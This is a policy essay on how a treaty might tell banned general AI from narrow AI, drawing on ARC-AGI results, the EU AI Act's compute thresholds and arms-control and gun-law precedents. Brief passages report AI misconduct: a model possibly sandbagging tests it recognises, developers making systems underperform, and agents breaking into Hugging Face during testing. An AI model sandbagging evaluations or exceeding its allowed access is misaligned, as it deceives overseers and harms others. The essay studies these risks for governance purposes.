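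| March | Four leading models | Under 1% | |
| May | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 81.2 percent for Fable 5.2, from results that the foundation released in December. If drafters had set a limit of 50 percent in April, no model would have been close to it, but GPT-6 Astra would have passed it about five months later, which is less time than most treaties take to come into force.

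A threshold that a model has passed may still be a good threshold. If ARC-AGI-3 really measured AGI, the September result would mean that OpenAI had built what the treaty forbids, and the test would have done its job. But hardly anyone drew that conclusion. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the ARC Prize organisers said that their test is a limited one in closed environments, and that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. (Gary Marcus is also one of the people behind *A Definition of AGI*.)

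The record of the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, supports the experts' caution about the test, although they did change their minds partly because a model had passed it. In May 2025 the best models scored 3 percent, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as little better than noise. In 2026 a competition entry by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 percent, and Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. That model is about a fiftieth of the size of Gemma-3-4B. A treaty that set its limit at 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 might have banned a small model that only solves puzzles.

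The larger models may also have benefited from their training data. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, when given a puzzle as a grid of bare numbers, reasoned about the correct colours, although it hadn't been told which number stood for which colour. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also thinks developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them, which would remove most of the need to learn during the test.

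The evidence is more mixed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It only tied with two other models on Witness, and did worse than its predecessor when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is consistent with Opus 5 having practised the kind of game in ARC-AGI-3, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it to. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels in private games, which the foundation had designed to differ from the public ones. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems able to learn unfamiliar games quickly, but the result doesn't show how well that ability would carry over to unfamiliar jobs.

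The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. This fits its aim of measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, which the paper describes as a moving target. Researchers need tests like that, but a treaty that switched to a harder test each time a model passed the old one would never ban anything.

### The setup can decide the result

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in an adapted one. In the standard setup, it can carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The gap is wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8 percent in the standard setup and 97.5 percent in an adapted one.

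Even within the standard setup, the result depends on the model's reasoning effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at the maximum. Under a 50 percent limit, the model would be legal at medium effort but illegal at the two higher settings. The test also cost more at medium effort, about $48,000 compared with $26,000 at the maximum, because the model made more moves.

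An inspector would need a rule about which setups count. In July, OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer.

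Another experiment shows why custom setups are a problem. The foundation hired researchers to write scaffolding while looking at only three of the games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers who wrote the program had supplied a strategy that suited some games but was useless in others.

Chollet's rule is a good start for a treaty. Inspectors should then take the highest score that any permitted setup produces, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will look for the best one. But setups keep improving after the test. Alexis Fox and colleagues won a prize in the 2026 competition for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. A model that inspectors cleared in spring might fail inspection in autumn because of a program like that, without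 any change to the model itself.

The treaty would also have to specify which version of a test's scoring rule applies, because the rule can change. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, systems had to match the second-best of ten people and got no extra credit for doing better. By late April, the rule compared them with a middling performer among the people who finished, and gave some credit for beating that person.

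### A worked example

A test for a treaty would need much more variety than grid games. In a hypothetical test, inspectors keep a large secret pool of tasks from many fields and draw 100 at random. Their own engineers get a fixed budget to adapt the system to each task. If the system passes more than 20, it counts as general.

Suppose that a system would pass a share *p* of the whole pool. The chance that it passes more than 20 of the 100 tasks is

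P = Σ C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), for *k* from 21 to 100

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 100. A system with a true pass rate of 15 percent should be cleared, but it has a 6.6 percent chance of passing more than 20 tasks through luck. A system with a true rate of 25 percent should count as general, but has a 14.9 percent chance of getting through as narrow.

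| Version of the test | Wrongly condemns a 15% system | Wrongly clears a 25% system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, limit of 20 | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| 100 tasks, limit of 17 | 23.7% | 3.8% |
| 400 tasks, limit of 80 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 100 tasks in 20 groups of five near-copies, limit of 20 | 17.0% | 41.5% |

A test that clears one in seven of the systems that should be banned is too lenient for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. Lowering the limit to 17 helps, but then almost a quarter of the systems with a true rate of 15 percent wrongly fail. Using more tasks reduces both errors, but a system with a true rate of exactly 20 percent has a close to even chance of passing whether the inspectors use 100 tasks or 400.

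The bottom row of the table shows the effect of filling the pool with similar tasks. If tasks come in groups of five so similar that a system passes either all five or none, 100 tasks give only as much information as 20. The ARC Prize Foundation checks for such similarity by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, it treats the games as probably too alike.

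Repeated attempts are also a danger. If a developer can make a trivial change and apply again, a 25 percent system has about a 55 percent chance of being cleared at least once in five tries. The treaty could prevent this by pooling the results of all attempts.

These error rates assume that the true pass rate depends only on the system, but it also depends on the pool of tasks. Take a system that passes 35 percent of tasks involving text and 5 percent of all others. If a third of the pool involves text, its true rate is 15 percent and the test will very probably classify it as narrow. If two-thirds does, its rate is 25 percent and the test will probably classify it as general. Both pools could be fair samples of human work under different definitions of it. The test therefore moves the problem of describing and listing tasks from the treaty's text to the committee that fills the pool. As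 with a closed list, the arguments at least take place before anyone sees a particular system.

The adaptation budget can reverse the verdict in the same way. If a system passes 15 percent of tasks with ten chip-hours per task and 25 percent with a hundred, the choice of budget will usually decide whether it is legal. MuZero would count as narrow if there were no budget, because it would fail every game it hadn't already trained on. AlphaFold would count as general with an unlimited budget, because engineers could train a new language model and attach it. The rules would also have to forbid engineers from attaching an existing general model, which would pass the tasks by itself.

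The budget expresses the redesign condition as a number, which the drafters still have to choose. But the test replaces the developer's estimate of how hard a redesign would be with an actual attempt, which is a considerable improvement.

Chip time would be affordable for small systems. At the prices Rank and colleagues use, ten hours on one chip for each of 100 tasks would cost about $3,000, though adapting the largest models would take far more chips. Writing the tasks would be harder. The foundation set up its own game studio to make 135 games, and a treaty would need thousands of tasks in many fields, plus new ones to replace those revealed by each test. Keeping the tasks secret could also cause problems in court, since a developer facing prison would want to examine the tasks its system had passed.

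### Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones

A system may deliberately underperform on a test of generality, or its developer may make it do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety report on those models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries that the new models' slightly lower scores on some biology tests may result from holding back. Testing also cannot begin until a system exists, which may be too late for the most dangerous ones.

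A high score on unfamiliar tasks is hard to fake, so it is good evidence that a system is general. A low score might mean that the system is narrow, that the inspectors used a poor setup, or that somebody deliberately made it fail. An exemption for narrow AI has to rely on low scores, which gives the developers who apply for it a reason to produce them.

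## How did the European Union turn generality and modification into numbers?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts special duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Companies therefore need to know which models count as general, and who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The legislators answered both questions in words, and in 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added numbers.

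### How the definition changed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so a program for marking exams would face stricter rules than a spam filter. A model with no particular purpose fits badly into this scheme. Anna Lenhart recounts in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, that the problem became urgent when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and that negotiators argued about general-purpose models until the last minute.

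In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to cover systems whose provider intended them for "generally applicable functions", such as translation, speech recognition and pattern detection. A provider could have avoided this definition by declaring a narrower intended use. In June 2023 the European Parliament preferred the term "foundation model", meaning a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This definition came close to a redesign condition because it depended on which tasks people could adapt the model to perform.

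Article 3(63) of the final text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however the company sells it, and that other developers can build into a variety of products. The definition mentions neither intention nor adaptation. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

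This sets a condition about tasks without specifying how many. It also lacks a measure of competence, as Stan Adams points out in another chapter of the handbook.

### A number for generality

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, companies received an official interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission had concluded that it could not write a precise list of the tasks a general model must perform, because the models' abilities and uses vary too much. Instead, it treats a model as probably general-purpose if

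- its training took more than 10²³ operations, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or turn text into images or video.

The reasons for using compute were mostly practical. Many small companies have to work out whether the law covers them, and they can usually estimate their training compute without much trouble. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, since training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

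The 10²³ figure comes indirectly from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. On its assumptions about chip speed, 10²³ operations would take one H100 chip about 56,000 hours and cost around $170,000 at $3 an hour.

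Even among those eight models, a larger model doesn't always take more compute to train. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, is below the compute threshold, while the smallest, with 600 million, is above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold because several of the models behind the lower figure came from universities and research non-profits, and it decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover. That is a reasonable decision about whom to regulate, but it is unrelated to how general the models are.

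The Commission included models that generate language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of images and videos. Google DeepMind's researchers classed image generation as narrow, so a treaty's drafters could find respectable support for calling image generators either general or narrow.

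The Commission also had a proposal for measuring generality directly, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written by outside experts for its research centre. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, had earlier proposed separate scores for capability and generality. To save developers work, the experts reduced an initial list of 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Assessors would test a model in each domain, compare it with people, and combine the results.

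Burden and colleagues call this a gold standard but set no pass mark and did not choose among several ways of averaging across the domains. They designed the method to stay relevant for about two years, which is sensible for a regulator's handbook but very short for a treaty.

### Models that pass the test and are still narrow

The test creates only a presumption. A model that passes is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range. The Commission gives ten examples.

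| What the developer trained the model for | Training compute | Indicative test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text from the internet and elsewhere | 10²⁴ | Passes | Probably general-purpose |
| Text, without a wide range of tasks | 10²² | Fails | Not general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Passes | Not general-purpose if that is all it does |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | Passes | The same |
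| Increasing the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Passes | The same |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | 10²⁴ | Passes | The same |
| Composing music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Passes | The same |
| Sound effects, with poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | Passes | The same |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | Fails | Not general-purpose |
| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | Fails | Not general-purpose |

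These conclusions are all sensible, but in six of the ten examples the model passes the numerical test and the Commission exempts it because it does few tasks. The number was supposed to replace phrases like "a narrow set of tasks", and the Commission offers no way to count tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. The examples are also easy, since none resembles a medical model that has to read English.

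Two of them don't quite fit the Commission's wording of the test. The test covers models that turn text into images, but the Commission counts programs that sharpen or repair a picture as passing, even though they start from a picture.

Google trained Gemma-3-4B, the small model from the retraining experiments, on 4 trillion tokens. With roughly 4 billion parameters, the training took about 6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹², or 9.6 × 10²², operations. That is 4 percent below the threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so an honest estimate could fall on either side. In a case this close, the regulator has to go back to the wording of the Act. Gemma is probably general-purpose either way, because it can write, translate, program and describe pictures, and a model with a wide enough range of tasks is general-purpose even below the threshold.

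The EU deals more firmly with general models sold as narrow products. The Act's definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, so selling a general model as a tax assistant does not make it narrow. The European Commission adds in a set of questions and answers that a model tuned for one task may still be general-purpose.

### The one-third rule

Under the Act's recitals, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the recitals do not specify how much change this takes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. A regulator can compare the original and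 modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or it can use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data used for the modification.

The Commission also used compute to measure modification. In principle, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes it when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

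This rule differs from the redesign condition in that it starts with a model that is already general and determines when responsibility for that model passes to someone else. But both need a way to measure significant change, and the Commission had to choose one.

The European Union made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. With a fixed threshold, a company could retrain a small model extensively without reaching it, while a modest change to a very large model would exceed it.

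Take a model that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that modifies it becomes a provider if it uses more than

(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵ operations

That is the compute threshold above which the Act presumes that an entirely new model poses systemic risk. On the Commission's assumptions, using that much compute would take about 5.6 million hours on an H100, which would cost about $17 million at $3 an hour.

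If the company does not know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, it must use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same modification can therefore make a company a provider if the original developer kept its figures secret, but not if it published them. The table applies both thresholds to some of the earlier adaptations, treating shares of cost as shares of compute where only costs are available.

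| Change to the model | Share of original | Operations | Provider if the original compute is known? | If it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction or scaffolding | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Fine-tuning to use tools, as with Toolformer | 0.1% | 3 × 10²² | No | No |
| Training to reason, at DeepSeek R1's share | 5% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning, at MiMo's estimated share | 25% | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
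| Very extensive retraining | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The rule leaves out nearly all the methods that adapt a model with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training a model to reason can improve it as much as using about ten times its original training compute, but a company could add reasoning to this model without becoming a provider. Removing a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning would not count either. The rule also has no running total, so three companies could each add 20 percent of the original compute in turn without any of them reaching the one-third threshold.

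The Commission wrote in its guidelines that few modifications might currently meet the threshold, and that the rule was mainly meant for a future in which companies spend more on modifications. It presents this as an advantage in its *General FAQ*, because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Even developers above the threshold only have to document their own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case they also take on the safety duties.

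The FAQ is also stricter about the threshold than the guidelines are. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of a significant change, so a dangerous modification that used less could still count as significant. According to the FAQ, a company becomes a provider "specifically when" it uses more than a third. If the Commission pursued a company that had used little compute to remove a model's safeguards, the company would probably cite the FAQ in its defense.

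The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment that supports a third over a tenth or a half. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed studies to link measures of modification to changes in behaviour. They doubted that anyone would soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

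Another approach classifies modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that counts system prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and fine-tuning "with substantial adjustments" count as substantial. The proposal would cover many of the low-compute changes that the one-third rule misses. It would also cover much harmless work, and someone would still have to decide which adjustments are substantial.

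The Act has a partial remedy in its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains that a system can move into a stricter category when somebody repurposes it for a high-risk area, regardless of the compute involved. But these rules are not yet in force, and in July 2026 the EU postponed most of them to December 2027 or later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

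### Enforcement and revision in 2026

The same amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, wider powers to investigate and inspect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

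Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Commission's draft rules of procedure followed in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, explains that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

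The two thresholds have probably not changed. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no newer version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026, but this looks like an error for 2025.

The Commission can revise the guidelines without amending the Act. Adams considers this their main strength but still expects them to lag slightly behind the most advanced models. One of several general weaknesses of compute limits, Lenhart adds, is that developers may try to stay just under a threshold when they could be making their models safer.

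### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful part for a treaty is the procedure for models with systemic risk. Companies allocate computing power before they start a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, even if training has not finished. A company may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base its argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add.

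A treaty could use nearly all of this. Inspectors would have a decision before training ends, and a developer could not escape the ban by putting filters around a general model. The presumption is also fairer than the one in the If Anyone Builds It treaty, because the developer can rebut it. For a ban, though, the developer should have to wait for that decision before starting training.

The EU's broad definition of a provider's model would also help with repeated small changes. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so the developer can't reset the baseline by calling a new version a new system. The definition doesn't cover changes made by a different company.

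Neither number would work well in a treaty that bans everything except narrow AI, because the consequences of a mistake would be so different. If the EU wrongly classes a small model as general-purpose, its developer has to write some technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the ban, the same mistake would make the model illegal, so a threshold of 10²³ would be far too low. The one-third rule would be too lenient. The Commission set it high to spare companies paperwork, and a treaty that allowed changes of that size without inspection would miss most of the ways to make a system more general.

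*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses a rule that would suit a ban better in this respect. It would require original developers to prevent customers from fine-tuning a model beyond a certain amount of compute. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could do this, but nobody can enforce such a limit once the weights are public.

A treaty ban that copied the Act's exemption for research models would have a serious gap, because it would not apply when a dangerous system first exists. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved. The Act can reasonably leave most unreleased models alone because it is mainly about products.

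Another problem is that the EU's standard for the most advanced models changes as models improve. The Act defines their "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the best models of the day, and the Commission does not regard this as a fixed level. A moving standard suits safety duties, which should focus on the newest and least understood models. But in a ban, it would make a forbidden model legal as soon as someone, perhaps outside the treaty, built a better one.

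The EU can also tolerate vague wording because it has institutions to interpret it. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and although its guidelines are not binding, the Court of Justice can issue binding rulings. The 27 member states had accepted the authority of both long before the AI Act. The United States and China share no such institutions, so a treaty between them would have to create some or leave each government to classify its own companies' models.

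## How have arms treaties and weapons laws dealt with convertible equipment?

Governments had to regulate convertible equipment long before AI. A rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead, and some pesticide factories could make nerve gas. Treaties and weapons laws have tried several ways of separating permitted equipment from forbidden equipment, and some would suit a redesign condition better than others.

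### A cruiser built for bigger guns

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 classed cruisers as heavy if they had guns above 6.1 inches (155 mm) and light if they did not, and it gave each navy a separate tonnage allowance for each class. Japan had used up its heavy allowance, so it built four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, but designed them so that they could later carry 8-inch guns. The treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it was leaving. In 1939 and 1940, Japanese dockyards replaced the ships' triple turrets with twin turrets of 8-inch guns.

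The new guns broke no treaty, because Japan was no longer bound by one. A redesign condition might not have helped either. A drafter could easily call the refits significant because they took months of dockyard work, but Japan had done the hard part years earlier, when it designed the ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a better rule. Article XIV prohibited peacetime preparations for turning merchant ships into warships, except for stiffening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches, but it covered no other ships. An AI treaty should forbid similar preparations in every system for which a developer claims the narrow exemption. An inspector might look for a network far larger than its one task needs, or a stored copy of the general model from which the developer made the narrow one.

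Preparing for conversion is especially valuable to a state that expects the treaty to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty, based on how quickly a company can build a very large data centre. The Washington treaty required two years' notice. A state whose approved systems were ready for conversion could have general AI within days after its notice period ended, while a state that had kept to the spirit of the treaty would have to start from scratch.

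### Trading range for payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement on exports that seven governments announced in 1987, applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg. An exporter could try to stay under the range limit by quoting the range with a heavy load, so the members also consider how far the rocket or drone would go with a lighter one.

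Take a hypothetical missile with 1,000 kg of structure, 3,800 kg of fuel, an 800 kg warhead and a range of 250 km. A rocket's final speed depends on the logarithm of its starting mass divided by its mass when the fuel is gone, and its range grows roughly with the square of that speed. With a 500 kg warhead, the range becomes about

250 × (ln(5,300 / 1,500) / ln(5,600 / 1,800))² ≈ 309 km

This ignores both air resistance and the effect of gravity during the burn, but it shows how a missile sold as a 250 km weapon could belong in the strictest category. In the 1980s, Iraqi engineers similarly roughly doubled the range of the Soviet Scud by cutting the weight of the warhead and adding fuel.

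The regime's definition of range also ignores operational restrictions, such as the reach of a drone's radio link. An AI treaty should likewise ignore a system's settings and restrictions, such as an invoice page that limits what users can do with a general model. This is harder for AI, because an inspector has to search for the best setup and may miss it, whereas a missile engineer can calculate the best trade-off from a few masses.

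### Purpose, type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. An ink factory can justify holding a few tonnes of it, but a government department that makes no ink probably can't justify a few hundred tonnes.

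Because the definition doesn't depend on a list of known poisons, it also covers new ones. It had always covered the Novichok nerve agents, for example, although the parties added them to the convention's lists only in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

Purpose alone would be a poor test for AI, as the EU's negotiators found when they considered relying on the provider's intentions. The convention makes purpose a workable test by checking it against type and quantity, which an inspector can observe. Quantity would not help with AI, because one copy of a model can become a million. Type is more promising, since a treaty could require that a system be no more general than its stated purpose needs. A company selling a scan reader would then have to explain why the product also writes computer code. Developers would sometimes have a good answer, but that answer might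 justify a very general system. Drexler's translator, for example, benefits from knowing chemistry and history.

### Eight kilograms and a conversion time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors use these figures to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect. The figures don't limit what a country may own, and some countries legally hold tonnes. They are open to criticism because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

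The IAEA's lesser-known estimates of conversion time are more useful for a redesign condition. They give the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency aims to detect a diversion of unused plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. It therefore checks easily converted material more often, without anyone having to decide whether the conversion is "significant".

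An AI treaty could set its inspection intervals in the same way. If engineers would need months to replace a protein model with a language model, inspectors might visit once or twice a year. But for a model like Gemma-3-4B, which an AI agent retrained in under ten hours, inspectors would have to come back several times a day. If a system can be converted faster than inspectors can practically return, the treaty should deny it the exemption.

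### "May readily be converted"

American firearms law comes closest to the redesign condition. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile with an explosive. Under "designed to", the maker's plan is enough, even if the conversion would take months. A comparable naval rule would have counted the Mogami class as heavy cruisers from the start. Under "may readily be converted", the plan is irrelevant and only the ease of conversion matters. The redesign condition has only this second part, but an AI treaty should probably have both.

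Companies later began to sell kits buyers could assemble into guns at home. Many sellers said the kits were not firearms and supplied them without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal regulator, responded with a rule, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022). It covers kits that a buyer can readily complete, as well as unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism.

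The rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The ATF then weighs eight factors, listed in TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). These factors transfer to AI quite easily, and the table applies them to retraining Gemma to write code and to a hypothetical attempt to make AlphaFold draft contracts by training a new language model.

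| Factor | Question about a gun kit | Gemma into a programmer | AlphaFold into a contract drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the work take? | Under ten hours | Probably weeks or months |
| Ease | How difficult is it? | An AI agent managed alone | A full training project |
| Expertise | What skills does it need? | An engineer's, which the agent supplied | A specialist team's |
| Equipment | What tools does it need? | One chip | A large cluster of chips |
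| Expense | What does it cost? | About $35 | Perhaps millions of dollars |
| Parts availability | Can the buyer easily get what is missing? | Yes | Yes, since text is plentiful |
| Scope | How much of the object must change? | A small set of added weights | Nearly everything |
| Feasibility | Would the work ruin the object? | No | No, but AlphaFold would contribute almost nothing |

The answers agree closely enough that no one needs to weight the factors. Gemma is readily convertible and AlphaFold isn't, which is the sensible result.

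A regulator who considered only parts availability could class even a pocket calculator program as convertible to general AI, because anyone can download an open language model and attach it in an afternoon at almost no cost. The same is true of AlphaFold. Considering scope as well avoids this result, because the attached model does all the new work and AlphaFold does none. The ATF's rule similarly exempts a raw casting or an unmachined body until it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon.

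Another part of the rule would suit AI well. A company that asks the ATF to classify a kit must also submit any tools, templates, instructions and marketing material that the seller makes available with it. A treaty could likewise require a developer applying for the narrow exemption to submit its fine-tuning software and user guides. If the guides explain how to make the model do other jobs, the developer is selling something very like a kit.

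American law regulates some conversion parts by themselves. The current definition of a machine gun, printed in AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026), includes any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. An AI version might cover a data set built to restore filtered knowledge to a model. It would leave out ordinary training software, which has many other uses, even though that software performs most of the conversion.

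### The starter gun as a yardstick

Gun makers and hobbyists challenged the ATF's rule, arguing that the 1968 Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame, however close to complete. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion focused mainly on one product, a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

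The Court first had to decide whether the kit was a "weapon". Gorsuch reasoned that words for man-made things usually describe their function, and that people often apply them to unfinished objects whose function is obvious. For example, someone who has just bought a flat-pack table from IKEA calls it a table even though it still needs hours of assembly.

The second question was whether 21 minutes of work counts as ready conversion. The Act gives no number of minutes, but it names starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, among the weapons it covers. A starter gun generally can't fire bullets and isn't designed to, so Congress must have thought it readily convertible. An earlier case had found that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. "Buy Build Shoot" needed no more time, effort, expertise or equipment than that,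 so it had to count as readily convertible too.

The Court applied the vague word "readily" by comparing two conversions, without deciding how many minutes the word allows. For a treaty drafter, this method is the most useful idea in the case. An AI treaty could similarly name a reference conversion, such as a specified fine-tuning job on a specified model. Any system that could be made general as easily as in that reference conversion would fail the redesign condition.

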